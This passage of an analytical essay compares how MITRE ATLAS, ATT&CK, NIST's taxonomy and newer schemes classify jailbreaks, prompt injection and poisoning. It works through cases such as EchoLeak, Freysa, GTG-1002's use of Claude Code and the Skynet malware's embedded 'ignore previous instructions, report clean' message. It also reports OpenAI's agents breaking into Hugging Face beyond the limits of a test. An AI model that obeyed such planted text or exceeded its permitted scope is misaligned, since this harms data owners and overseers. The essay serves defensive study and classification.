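The entry's maturity rating is also hard to explain. PromptRiskDB gives it as Demonstrated, one level below the rating for prompt injection, although people have jailbroken public chatbots for years. McHugh cites a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that researchers collected from ordinary use. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry may be out of date, or MITRE may look for incidents in which an organisation was the victim, which would leave out most cases of users getting a chatbot to say something it shouldn't.

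Security breaches and misuse need different responders. If an assistant leaks a company's files, the company's security team has to find out which files leaked, block the route they took and restrict the assistant's permissions. If a customer gets dangerous instructions from a public chatbot, the provider has to decide whether to suspend the customer's account and how to retrain the model, while the security team at the customer's employer may have nothing to investigate.

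This doesn't make the shared entry a mistake, since the attacks listed in ATT&CK often need several responders too. After a phishing attack, an administrator may block the sender, a bank may stop a payment and a manager may arrange more training. The objection shows only that the label "jailbreak" isn't enough to decide who should act.

### Whether a refusal is a privilege boundary

MITRE lists the jailbreak under Privilege Escalation, which treats it as more than misuse by a user. Brodt and colleagues give the fullest argument for this view in their paper on promptware, where jailbreaking is the stage after initial access. They argue that a model has many capabilities that its training or its operator's instructions stop it from using, and that these limits work as a privilege boundary, which a jailbreak crosses.

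They concede that this differs from privilege escalation in ordinary computing, because a model has no user accounts or root access. Root is the account that can do anything on many systems. ATLAS defines Privilege Escalation in the ordinary sense, as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network. Its examples include root and administrator accounts, but the last example is an account with permission to perform a specific function. A jailbreak might just fit that example. Someone who tricks a website into giving them a free download reserved for paying customers has gained a function that the owner withheld. A user who gets forbidden text from a model has arguably done the same.

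*Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), the security company Kodem's review of an earlier version of the promptware paper, places the real boundary outside the model rather than in its refusals. For Kodem, the boundary consists of the rules about which tools the model may use, the software that enforces them, the restricted environment in which its code runs and the points where a person has to approve an action. Kodem argues that many serious agent failures need no jailbreak, because the model works as designed and the system around it allows too much. A team that treats refusals as the boundary may strengthen them and leave the agent's permissions too broad.

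Kodem sells software that enforces rules on agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But David C at the NCSC, who isn't selling anything, gives much the same advice. Brodt and colleagues partly agree, writing that an injected instruction may need no jailbreak if it asks for something the model would normally do.

Comparing what an attacker can do before and after the attack settles some of the dispute. Jailbreaking a plain chatbot lets a user receive forbidden text, but gives him no new access to accounts, files or tools. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot, let someone who could send an employee an email read parts of the company's confidential files, although Copilot's own permissions never changed. By MITRE's definition, EchoLeak is a better example of privilege escalation than the chatbot jailbreak.

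McHugh (August 2026) draws a similar distinction within privilege escalation, between alignment bypass and capability abuse. In alignment bypass, the attacker defeats the training or instructions that would make a model refuse. McHugh's example is the "Do Anything Now" prompt, in which a user asks a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. In capability abuse, the attacker gets an agent to use permissions it already has, and there may be no refusal to overcome. McHugh classes EchoLeak mainly as capability abuse, but an attack can involve both or neither.

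One of McHugh's examples also shows that a user can breach a system's security, so asking whether the attacker is the user isn't enough to tell a breach from misuse. In an authorised test, his team attacked a system in which several agents managed customer accounts. They sent a message disguised as part of an approved diagnostic, which led one agent to pass a database query containing an SQL injection to a tool. The results came back in the chat. The person typing was entitled to use the system, but in a real attack the stolen records would have belonged to other customers.

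McHugh's division doesn't exactly match the one between breach and misuse. An outsider who emails an assistant may have to bypass its alignment to make it leak its owner's data, and that is a breach. A user who tells his own agent to send thousands of spam messages is relying on permissions he gave it, and that is misuse. McHugh's labels describe how the attacker got the model to act, but not who had the right to give the order or who was hurt.

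Some attacks also fall on both sides of the division. McHugh lists delayed tool invocation, the technique used in the calendar-invitation attack, as alignment bypass. But that attacker wanted the assistant to open a video call, which an assistant may do for its owner every day, so the attack had little alignment to bypass. Under capability abuse, McHugh also mentions a calendar attack that reached Zoom, and that label seems more informative for a defender.

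### Five cases

The table applies the definitions of breach and misuse to five events. The last column gives the matrix with the most relevant entries for each event, though MITRE may not have published a case study of it.

| Case | Adversary | Victim | Rule broken | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains forbidden text from a chatbot | The user | Outsiders, or no one | The provider's usage policy | ATLAS |
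| A player talks the Freysa agent into paying out about $47,000 | The player | Arguably no one, since the game invited the attempt | The agent's instruction never to pay | ATLAS |
| A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak its owner's data | An outsider who plants the instruction | The owner of the data | The owner's control over who may see it | ATLAS, with ATT&CK for any later intrusion |
| GTG-1002 uses Claude to break into networks | A state-sponsored group | The organisations attacked | Anthropic's usage policy and the targets' access controls | ATT&CK for the intrusions, ATLAS for the jailbreak |
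| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No human attacker | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's access controls and the limits of the test | ATT&CK for the actions |

Getting forbidden text from a chatbot is clearly misuse. ATLAS has a technique for this, but few of the matrix's other columns apply. How the user then uses the text matters most, and the chatbot's system logs won't record that.

Freysa's rules permitted what would otherwise look like theft. Its developers set it up in November 2024 as a public game, told the agent never to release its prize money and charged players for each message. Most of the fees went into the prize. The winner wrote a message that redefined the agent's payment function as one for receiving money and then offered a contribution. To accept the contribution, the agent called the function, which paid out the entire prize. The developers had invited people to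 try to make the agent pay, and the other players had paid their fees knowing that someone might win.

If a customer had sent a similar message to a shop's refund assistant, the shop would have been the victim of fraud. The technique would be the same, but nobody would have authorised the attempt. A matrix entry based on the message alone would be the same for the game and the fraud.

Freysa also supports Kodem's view of where the boundary lies. A Google paper that Willison reviewed describes a policy engine, ordinary software that checks an agent's actions before they happen. In one example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. A shop could put a similar limit on refunds, so that no wording could get its assistant to pay out $47,000. Freysa's developers left the decision to the model because that was the point of the game.

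The assistant that leaks its owner's data is the clearest breach of the five. The person who planted the instruction had no right to the data, and the owner never agreed to share it. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack with EchoLeak. Security teams already have procedures for data leaks, and ATLAS can help them describe how the leak began.

The GTG-1002 attacks were both misuse and a breach. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The operators pretended to work for a legitimate security firm and split the job into tasks that looked harmless on their own. They were customers who had broken Anthropic's rules, so it could ban their accounts. The organisations attacked faced intruders, and their first response was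 much the same whether a person or a model had entered the commands.

ATT&CK covers the intrusions well because they took place in ordinary networks. In its October 2026 release, MITRE added a campaign entry for a similar case, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. ATLAS is useful for the part Anthropic could see, where the operators got past the model's refusals.

The campaign also weakens Willison's 2024 estimate that jailbreaks mostly cause embarrassment, because it began with a jailbreak and harmed outsiders. It isn't quite the worst case he described, since a state-sponsored group presumably had people who could break into networks without Claude.

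In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports on the break-in in August. It had no human attacker, and nobody had jailbroken the agents or hidden instructions to make them attack the company. No user had a forbidden purpose either, so the event wasn't misuse.

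It was still a breach from Hugging Face's side, because the agents overrode the company's authority over its own systems. Its defenders could label the agents' actions with ATT&CK much as they would label a human intruder's. The matrix works less well for OpenAI, which needed to know why its agents went beyond the test and how they got out. ATT&CK's tactic descriptions begin with "The adversary is trying to", which is an awkward way for a developer to describe its own product.

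Models have also followed the wrong instructions without any adversary, on a much smaller scale. In June 2024, Willison described a chatbot connected to the documentation for his software. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil because it had retrieved a sample command from the documentation that told a model to pretend to be one. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection. An analyst could match it to a technique in ATLAS but would have to invent an attacker to assign it a tactic.

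### How developers treat reports of jailbreaks

Companies have to decide whether a jailbreak is a security problem when they write the rules for bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounty Google opened for its AI products in October 2025 pays for attacks that make a product act against a victim's account or leak a victim's data, but not for jailbreaks. Google asks people to report harmful output through the product's feedback tools, where the teams that work on the model can study it. OpenAI's security bounty also excluded jailbreaks in 2025.

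Both companies sorted reports roughly as the critics recommend. A report of a stolen email goes to the people who fix security flaws, and a report of an offensive answer goes to the people who train models.

Developers made an exception for jailbreaks that could lead to very serious harm. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat a ten-question test on biological and chemical dangers.

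These programmes applied computer security methods to misuse. Outsiders looked for jailbreaks and reported them in confidence, and the companies paid for those that worked. The companies cared less about whether the finder was authorised to use the model than about how much restricted output the method unlocked and how much harm that output could do. ATLAS, by contrast, uses the same entry for a trick that produces a single rude joke and a method that defeats nearly every refusal.

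A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on that difference. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said it understood that a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted the order. It called the method narrow and non-universal, and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass.

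Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the White House's report on the jailbreak. By her account, researchers gave the models code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it when asked. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris said this was ordinary defensive work and not a bypass of the model's safeguards.

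By her account, the test was neither a breach nor misuse. The researchers were entitled to use the model, there was no victim, and Anthropic wants its models to fix faulty code. Yet the model had refused one wording and accepted another, which is how many jailbreaks work, so an analyst could reasonably apply the ATLAS label. The government may have known more than it told Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence, and both published accounts come from critics of the order. Even so, calling the test a jailbreak did very little to establish whether anyone was in danger.

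### The reply that one input can serve both purposes

One argument for a shared entry is that attackers use the same methods for misuse and for security breaches. Brodt and colleagues note that an injected prompt often includes a jailbreak. For example, a user might tell a chatbot to play a character without rules so that it will write something forbidden, and an outsider can put the same request in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant will ignore its restrictions. If two matrices listed these separately, researchers would have to describe each new method twice, and defenders who checked only one matrix could miss what others had recorded in the other.

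Research on how models tell one speaker from another supports this reply. Developers mark text with tags to show whether it comes from the operator, the user or the model's own reasoning. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work Willison summarises, found that models rely more on the style of a text than on its tag. A user could add a passage that imitated the model's private reasoning and claimed that policy allowed the request under some absurd condition, and some models would comply. When the researchers rewrote such passages in a different style but kept the meaning, the average attack success rate in their data fell from 61% to 10%.

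They call this "role confusion" and see it as a central problem for defences against prompt injection too. A web page or an email can imitate a trusted speaker just as a user's message can. Teaching a model to recognise where text really came from would make jailbreaks of this kind harder and also protect assistants from prompt injection by outsiders.

Willison accepts that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a lot. Researchers have found strings of odd-looking characters that make models drop their refusals, and he notes that attackers can use such strings to get past prompt injection defences, especially those that rely on another AI model for detection. He objects to treating the risks as the same, which a shared list of methods doesn't require.

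The reply is convincing for techniques, because a technique describes how an attacker reaches a goal. ATT&CK has one entry for scheduling a task, whether an intruder wants to keep access after a reboot or run something with higher permissions, and the tactic records the purpose. In ATLAS, however, the tactics for a jailbreak don't separate the purposes that matter most to the people who respond to it.

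MITRE could keep its single jailbreak entry and ask analysts to also record who supplied the text and whose data or permissions it reached. Suppose a log contains a message instructing a model to play a character without rules. If a customer typed it and received a forbidden recipe, the provider's abuse team should handle the case. If it arrived in a supplier's email and the assistant then opened the payroll files, the security team should respond immediately.

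## Other ways to describe the same attacks

Recording who supplied a jailbreak and whose data it reached would add two fields to an ATLAS entry. A tactic matrix like ATLAS divides an attack into actions and sorts them by purpose, while other schemes start from a different unit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies an attack as a whole, by what the attacker wants to damage and what the attacker controls. McHugh breaks the text of a prompt injection into parts. InjectLab, a matrix from 2025, keeps the columns but fills them with ways of manipulating a model through language.

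### What each scheme divides

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy. They classify an attack by five things:

- the type of system, which is either predictive, like a malware detector, or generative, like a chatbot
- the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, such as training or deployment
- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data or permission to send the model queries
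- the attacker's knowledge of the system, from everything (white-box) to almost nothing (black-box)

An attacker may want to stop other people from using a predictive system (availability), make it give the answers he wants (integrity), or extract information about the model or its training data (privacy). For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, where someone gets around the protections a developer has built against harmful uses.

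This scheme classifies the Cylance bypass as a single evasion attack. It takes place at deployment and violates integrity, and the attacker can alter the files the detector examines and query a copy of the detector. The scheme omits the six steps that MITRE lists for the same case, including any mention of the detailed logs that revealed the scores. But it states what an attacker needs, which a company can compare with what outsiders can do to its own system.

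McHugh divides a prompt injection into seven parts. Five are in the injected text, and the other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, are outside it. The table shows the parts for David C's example of a job candidate who hid an instruction to a recruiter's model in his CV. The instruction is assumed to be in white text on a white page.

| Part | Its job | In the CV |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Looks like ordinary material, so that people accept it and the system retrieves it | The CV |
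| Delivery vector | Brings the text to the model, directly from a user or indirectly through content the model reads | Indirect, through the job application |
| Concealment | Hides the instruction from people, filters or the model's safety training | White letters on white |
| Context-break | Ends the trusted instructions, so that what follows looks like a new one | The order to ignore previous instructions |
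| Privilege escalation | Overcomes a refusal, or misuses permissions the system already has | Misuses the model's role in judging candidates |
| Payload | States what the attacker wants done | Approve him for interview |
| Return channel | Carries the result back to the attacker | None needed |

The context-break works like the quotation mark in an SQL injection. An attack doesn't always have every part. For example, a jailbreak typed into a chatbot usually needs only a payload and some way past the refusal.

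McHugh wants analysts to label the attacker's goal and ignore the wording. Asking an agent to "pull the active account record" or to dump the customer's row from the database would get the same label, because both lead to the same query. If the attacker has several goals, the analyst lists them in order. A separate field records whether the instructions persist, for example in an assistant's memory.

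*InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) stays closest to ATT&CK. Its matrix has 19 techniques under six tactics: Prompt Injection, Role Override, Execution Hijack, Identity Deception, Output Manipulation and Multi-Agent Exploitation. One technique is getting a chatbot to leak its hidden instructions by asking for a summary of them. Each technique comes with detection and mitigation advice and a small test file with a prompt, a safe response and an unsafe one.

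Several of InjectLab's six tactics are methods, although Howard describes them all as the adversary's objectives. An attacker injects a prompt to get data or a payment, which is why ATLAS lists prompt injection as a technique. InjectLab's columns therefore show less about the purpose of an attack than ATT&CK's do. Howard justified a new matrix partly by the lack of detail in ATLAS on attacks through language, but MITRE has since added many entries on language models and agents.

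### The Skynet sample

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded malware to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The malware's author had named it Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet as a half-finished program that checks whether it is running on an analyst's virtual machine, reads files including a private login key, and sets up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. It prints the stolen data on the screen but never sends it anywhere.

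Unusually, the program assembles a plain English message in its memory for any AI model examining the code. The message contains instructions to ignore earlier instructions and report that the file is clean. Security analysts had begun to use language models to read malware, and some of these setups let the model run commands.

The attempt failed when Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The Stack reports that the attempt also failed consistently in better production systems with basic checks, and doubts that a virus scanner built on a language model would treat the passage as an instruction. Check Point's two tests are too few to give a success rate, but Check Point thought the wording was crude and that a working version would need far more skill.

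MITRE and McHugh have both classified the sample. The NIST row below applies the taxonomy's categories to it.

| Scheme | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Eight steps under six tactics, from writing the prompt to the attempted theft of files, with notes that the injection and the theft failed | Which part of the text does what |
| NIST | An indirect prompt injection against a generative system at deployment, meant to violate its integrity | The rest of the malware, the way the text works, and the failure |
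| Component model | The program as carrier, the text assembled in memory as concealment, "mark benign" as the aim, and no return channel | The checks for virtual machines, the file theft and the Tor connection |

An analyst responding to an infection would want the ATLAS record, because the malware could steal a login key even if its prompt injection never worked. PromptRiskDB's copy of that record, *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, lists Credential Access, Collection and Exfiltration as separate steps. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave such actions to conventional security taxonomies.

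The component model is more useful to someone looking for the next such sample. A later author would probably write a better passage, perhaps in another language, and a search for Skynet's wording would miss it. A search for programs that carry instructions telling an AI model to mark them as harmless, with no return channel, would find both. McHugh expects related attacks on AI assistants in security operations, for example to make them suppress an alert or not escalate it to a person.

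The records also differ on how the text reached the model. PromptRiskDB shows that MITRE labelled the injection Direct, while McHugh calls it indirect. McHugh's label fits MITRE's own definition of indirect injection better, since an analyst gives the model a suspicious file as data to examine.

MITRE ATLAS contains another case like this. Release 5.1.0 of its data file includes two demonstrations from February 2024 by the security blog Embrace the Red. In one, Google's Gemini read an email with planted instructions, and in the other, ChatGPT read a shared document with planted instructions. MITRE labelled the first Direct and the second Indirect. A team searching ATLAS for the Indirect label would miss both the Gemini case and Skynet.

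Analysts applying McHugh's rules could differ in similar ways. Under those rules, an order to ignore previous instructions counts as a context-break, yet his summary of Skynet lists no context-break. He also records a weak attempt at alignment bypass, a label that his rules limit to text meant to change what a model refuses to do. The passage in Skynet is meant to produce a false verdict, so another analyst could reasonably leave the alignment-bypass field empty.

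InjectLab would cover only the passage of text. Its column names suggest that an analyst could put the passage under Prompt Injection, because it overrides the model's instructions, or under Output Manipulation, because it contains a request for a false report.

### Poisoning a spam filter

A poisoning attack shows which schemes depend on a prompt. Researchers have known about such attacks since before language models. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first ones to 2006 work on detecting computer worms and 2008 work on spam filters.

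Suppose a company trains its spam filter on messages that users have marked as spam or harmless. An attacker opens several accounts, sends messages containing an odd phrase, and marks them all as harmless. The filter learns to associate the phrase with harmless mail. Months later, the attacker adds the phrase to real spam, which gets through. The attacker never gives the filter an instruction, and the filter couldn't follow one.

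NIST's taxonomy describes this attack precisely, as backdoor poisoning, which violates integrity and requires the attacker to control both some of the training data and the messages he sends later. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that require both. They also distinguish attackers who can choose the labels on their training examples, as this one does, from those who can't. If the company had its own staff label every message, the attacker would need a harder version of the attack, which the taxonomy lists separately.

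MITRE ATLAS also covers the attack, but less neatly, because poisoning appears in its definitions of both Persistence and AI Attack Staging. An analyst could place the false examples under either. The spam that gets through months later belongs under Defense Evasion, because the attacker is avoiding a filter that uses AI.

The component model barely applies to the spam filter, because it defines the payload as an instruction for a model to carry out, and that attack contains no such instruction. It does cover some related attacks on language models. If an attacker plants a document containing instructions in a collection that an assistant searches, the analyst can fill in most of the parts and record that the text persists in the collection. The persistence field also has a value for backdoors that an attacker introduces by retraining a language model. InjectLab leaves out poisoning during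 training, which Howard lists among its limits.

The security company Trend Micro submitted a case to ATLAS based on a data-poisoning attack on an AI model in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Its researchers found more than 8,000 exposed registries, the stores from which servers fetch containers. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents. The researchers also found 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited.

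An attacker who can write to a registry that holds a finished model can alter the model's parameters directly, without touching the training data. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning. A defender would investigate data poisoning by searching the training examples, and model poisoning by comparing the stored file with a clean copy. But the taxonomy doesn't cover the break-in at the registry, which the columns of ATLAS and ATT&CK describe well.

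NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS are therefore general, while the component model and InjectLab are tools for language models. This limits where people can use them, but it is not a fault in a scheme designed for prompts.

### Rates, fixes, stages and misuse

None of the three schemes gives success rates for its entries, so the objection about attacks that work only some of the time applies to all of them. McHugh comes closest to answering it by recommending that each record give an expected range for the attack success rate instead of a yes or no. The record would still need to state the test conditions for that range.

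McHugh also proposes measuring how the labels relate to success rates across families of models. Defenders could then learn things that a list of techniques can't show, for example whether injections with a context-break work more often than those without. One hint comes from a 2023 study he cites of attacks on applications built on language models, in which attacks that combined several context-breaks worked better than those that used one.

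Each InjectLab test file describes a safe and an unsafe response, so a team could run a test 200 times and calculate the rate of unsafe responses. But Howard's program only copies the prompt to the clipboard, and the user has to paste it into a chatbot and judge the response.

NIST's taxonomy covers fixes better than a bare list of mitigations, because Vassilev and colleagues discuss the defences for each class of attack along with their limits. They contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where researchers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and people adopt many defences because they "appear to work in practice". Readers who have seen that warning are less likely to assume that installing a filter solves the problem. McHugh assumes that some risk will remain, and suggests attaching a CVE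 identifier, like the one EchoLeak received, when a product has a definite flaw. His model lists no defences because he designed it to describe attacks.

The objection about stages is much weaker against both NIST and McHugh. The stages in NIST's taxonomy are stages in the life of the model, so an attack that succeeds in one inference happens at deployment, and nobody would look for missing steps. McHugh says the seven parts of an attack need not follow one another in time, and all seven can belong to one email. Order matters only in the list of aims, for example when an attacker first asks which tools an agent has and then uses one to read files. For an attack spread over several messages, the analyst writes a series of records.

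Each scheme gains this by leaving out other information. NIST's entry for Skynet doesn't show what the malware did first. McHugh's record of a single email shows what the text was for, but not where in the system a defender could have stopped it. For people who need both views, McHugh links the parts of his scheme to the stages of the Promptware Kill Chain, but he warns that the two don't correspond one to one.

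NIST handles misuse best, because its index of attacks has a separate heading for it. The index lists prompt injection in general under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, but indirect prompt injection only under the first three. A customer who tricks a chatbot into giving him a forbidden recipe commits a misuse violation. If he uses the same trick to read another customer's records, the attack is a privacy compromise. NIST distinguishes the two cases by the attacker's goal, while the ATLAS tactics for a jailbreak don't distinguish them. For GTG-1002, the operators' jailbreak of Claude would count as misuse, but the taxonomy wouldn't cover their break-ins.

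McHugh's record doesn't include the victim or whether the attacker was entitled to use the system. Indirect attacks usually come from outsiders, so the delivery field gives a clue, but not a reliable one. The breach in McHugh's own SQL injection test began with a message typed by a user. InjectLab's columns don't separate breach from misuse either, so Role Override could describe a user who wants a rude joke or one trying to access the payroll.

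### What evidence supports each scheme

A sensible-looking scheme can still fail in use if analysts apply it differently from one another or its labels don't help them find attacks. Neither McHugh nor Howard reports having several people label the same attacks and comparing the results.

NIST's taxonomy has the broadest support. Its six writers came from NIST, the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security, Northeastern University and Cisco. They reviewed the research literature, consulted experts and revised a draft after public comments. This is good evidence that the categories match what researchers study, but weaker evidence about what criminals do. A literature review also can't show whether two analysts would pick the same entry for Skynet.

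The index also has minor flaws. Data poisoning has the same identifier under availability and integrity, whereas model poisoning has three, one each for availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. Software that counted incidents by identifier would therefore treat the two kinds of poisoning differently. Since June 2025, the publication page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins.

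McHugh supports his model with worked examples, including EchoLeak and Skynet. He also cites an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues, who sorted jailbreak methods into seven families. When they included their taxonomy in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 detected 78.0% of jailbreaks, up from 65.9%. McHugh takes this as support for structured labels in general but says it doesn't validate his seven fields. His caution is justified, because the experiment tested a different set of labels and only on jailbreaks, most of which make little use of a carrier or a return channel. He also expects analysts to disagree about where one of an attacker's aims ends and the next begins.

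Howard claims the least for InjectLab, which he wrote as a student and independent researcher. He describes it as resting more on "structured conjecture" and practical work than on formal research. He drew the techniques from published attacks, jailbreaks shared by users and existing frameworks, and left validation by academics and security teams for later. His tests could be a starting point for trying out a chatbot, but there is little reason yet to prefer his six columns to those of ATLAS.

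### Replacing the matrix or adding to it

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to give researchers, developers and standards writers a common language. A company could use it to decide which attacks to prepare for, based on what outsiders can access, and still label incidents with ATLAS.

InjectLab is the closest to a replacement for ATLAS, because Howard built a new matrix with its own identifiers. But he presents it as filling a gap in ATLAS, and it covers only attacks made through language. A team that adopted it would still need ATLAS to describe a poisoned spam filter and ATT&CK to describe a stolen password.

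McHugh proposes adding fields for the seven parts he uses to describe a prompt injection. ATLAS would supply the names of tactics and techniques, and ATT&CK would cover whatever reaches ordinary software, such as the SQL injection in his test. For Skynet, this would keep MITRE's eight steps and attach a record of the seven parts to the steps that concern the prompt.

McHugh proposes sharing these records by mapping them into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), the standard format for exchanging threat reports between organisations. A STIX report consists of linked entries that software can read, for example for a piece of malware, the technique it uses and the group behind it. A companion standard, TAXII, governs how computers send each other these reports. A bank that received such a report on Skynet could search its files for other programs with the same aim and no return channel,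 without knowing the original wording.

STIX has no standard fields for a carrier or a context-break, but people can write extensions that define additional fields for the receiving software. The first item on McHugh's list of next steps is an extension for his fields, together with a table linking them to ATLAS. Until someone writes the extension, two companies could adopt his model but name the fields differently, and their software couldn't match one company's records with the other's.

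## The matrix as a shared vocabulary for security teams

Supporters of ATT&CK and ATLAS say a matrix solves the problem of companies using different names for the same behaviour. In their view, it gives testers, analysts and model builders a shared name, so they can file an attack on a model alongside other intrusions and handle it with existing routines. They don't think it also has to explain how models fail.

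Suppose a bank's testers hide instructions in an invoice and get the bank's AI assistant to reveal account data. They record the attack under the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection. Even if nobody can explain why the model followed the hidden instructions, an analyst can then search past incidents for the same entry, look up the mitigations MITRE lists there, and ask the engineers who run the assistant which ones they have applied.

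Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as a "common taxonomy for both offense and defense", and it was used that way in the experiment it came from. Red teams can use it to plan a test that imitates a particular hacking group, and defenders can use it to check which of that group's behaviors they would detect. Defenders can also use it to compare groups that behave alike but use different tools. In slides on threat intelligence, MITRE (2019) told analysts that ATT&CK would let them "communicate in a common language".

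The matrix can serve as a common language without success rates, patches or columns that match separate steps, so most of the objections to it don't refute this defence. But the defence holds only if security teams use the terms, apply them in the same way and make better decisions as a result.

### The 2020 case for a machine-learning matrix

In 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. It became ATLAS the following year. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 of them indicated that they "don't have the right tools in place to secure their ML systems" and were looking for guidance. Security analysts generally regarded attacks on machine learning as a future concern.

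The survey was small, and at most it shows that security staff were unprepared and wanted help. Their shortage of tools doesn't mean they lacked names for attacks. A catalogue of attacks could reasonably be part of the help they wanted, but it wouldn't secure a system by itself.

Microsoft justified the layout by its intended readers. It called the security of machine learning "an infosec problem" and chose analysts as the main audience. Many analysts knew ATT&CK, so they would not have to learn a new framework if the matrix had the same structure. Microsoft kept the layout even though it accepted the critics' main factual point, describing attacks on machine learning as "inherently different from traditional attacks on corporate networks".

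The second reason for a common layout still holds. Microsoft had found that attackers combine phishing and movement between computers with attacks on the model itself. A common layout lets an analyst put both in one record, as MITRE did with the Skynet malware, whose author tried to fool an AI model and also wrote code to steal a login key.

MITRE's 2023 fact sheet on ATLAS quotes Microsoft as saying that the framework has become "the de facto Rosetta Stone for security professionals". A MITRE press release from the same month attributes the words to Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft (MITRE, 2023). Microsoft created the matrix with MITRE, so the praise comes from a partner rather than an independent user.

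Comparing the matrix to the Rosetta Stone works up to a point. Scholars learned to read the stone's Egyptian text because it carried the same decree in Greek, which they knew. Security analysts can use their knowledge of ATT&CK in the same way, but the method worked for the scholars because the texts had the same content. When MITRE files a chatbot's refusal under Defense Evasion, an analyst who knows that column from antivirus software has no equivalent to work from.

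Many security teams already use CALDERA, a MITRE tool that automatically imitates intruders' attacks. In early 2023 the ATLAS team released two plug-ins for it, Arsenal and Almanac, which add ATLAS techniques and profiles of adversaries who target AI. A team that knows CALDERA can therefore test a model without buying or learning a separate system.

### Who uses the terms

There is little doubt that security teams use ATT&CK as a shared vocabulary. Crossman, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Multi-label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging*, describe how security specialists label threat reports, vulnerability descriptions and attack scenarios with its tactics and techniques. The researchers work at the bank JPMorganChase and are building software for this task, which suggests that people use the labels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security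 Agency advises organisations to map their raw data to ATT&CK techniques.

The evidence for ATLAS is thinner, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the project. Siva Kumar told MITRE that Microsoft had automated parts of the framework to assess the risks of its critical AI systems continuously. By 2023 MITRE counted well over 100 collaborating organisations. The sixteen that took part in the recent expansion of ATLAS, and Trend Micro, which submitted a case study, evidently think the vocabulary is worth maintaining, but contributing to a catalogue is different from using it to respond to alerts.

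Howard and McHugh each found ATLAS lacking and devised their own scheme, but both present their work as an addition to ATLAS. Their use of ATLAS as a reference point, despite their criticisms, is better evidence that it is, to some extent, a shared vocabulary.

### Thirty-seven threats, labelled by different vendors

It is easier for security teams to share a vocabulary than to apply it consistently. The most thorough study of how security companies apply ATT&CK is *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024), which examined endpoint detection products. These products monitor a company's computers and raise an alert when activity matches a rule. For example, one rule detects the use of a Windows utility to clear a computer's logs, and has the ATT&CK label Indicator Removal. Security analysts typically choose these labels using their own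 judgement.

Virkud and colleagues copied four rule sets in October 2022. Three came from the commercial products Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and the fourth, Sigma, is a public collection with hundreds of contributors. The version of ATT&CK they used had 191 techniques.

| Rule set | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques with at least one rule | Share of all techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
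| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

To compare the labels, they searched the three commercial sets for rules that mention a specific threat, such as a piece of malware, a hacking group or a known vulnerability. They found 191 threats, of which 37 appeared in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared any technique, and the labels matched completely for only one. Across all 37 threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%.

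These figures probably overstate the disagreement. The rules that mention the criminal group FIN7 are labeled with 14 techniques in total (nine from Splunk, three from Elastic and two from Carbon Black), with no overlap. But FIN7 does many things, and each vendor may have written rules for different ones, so different labels don't necessarily mean the vendors disagree. Virkud and colleagues acknowledged this and then looked for rules that detect the same action.

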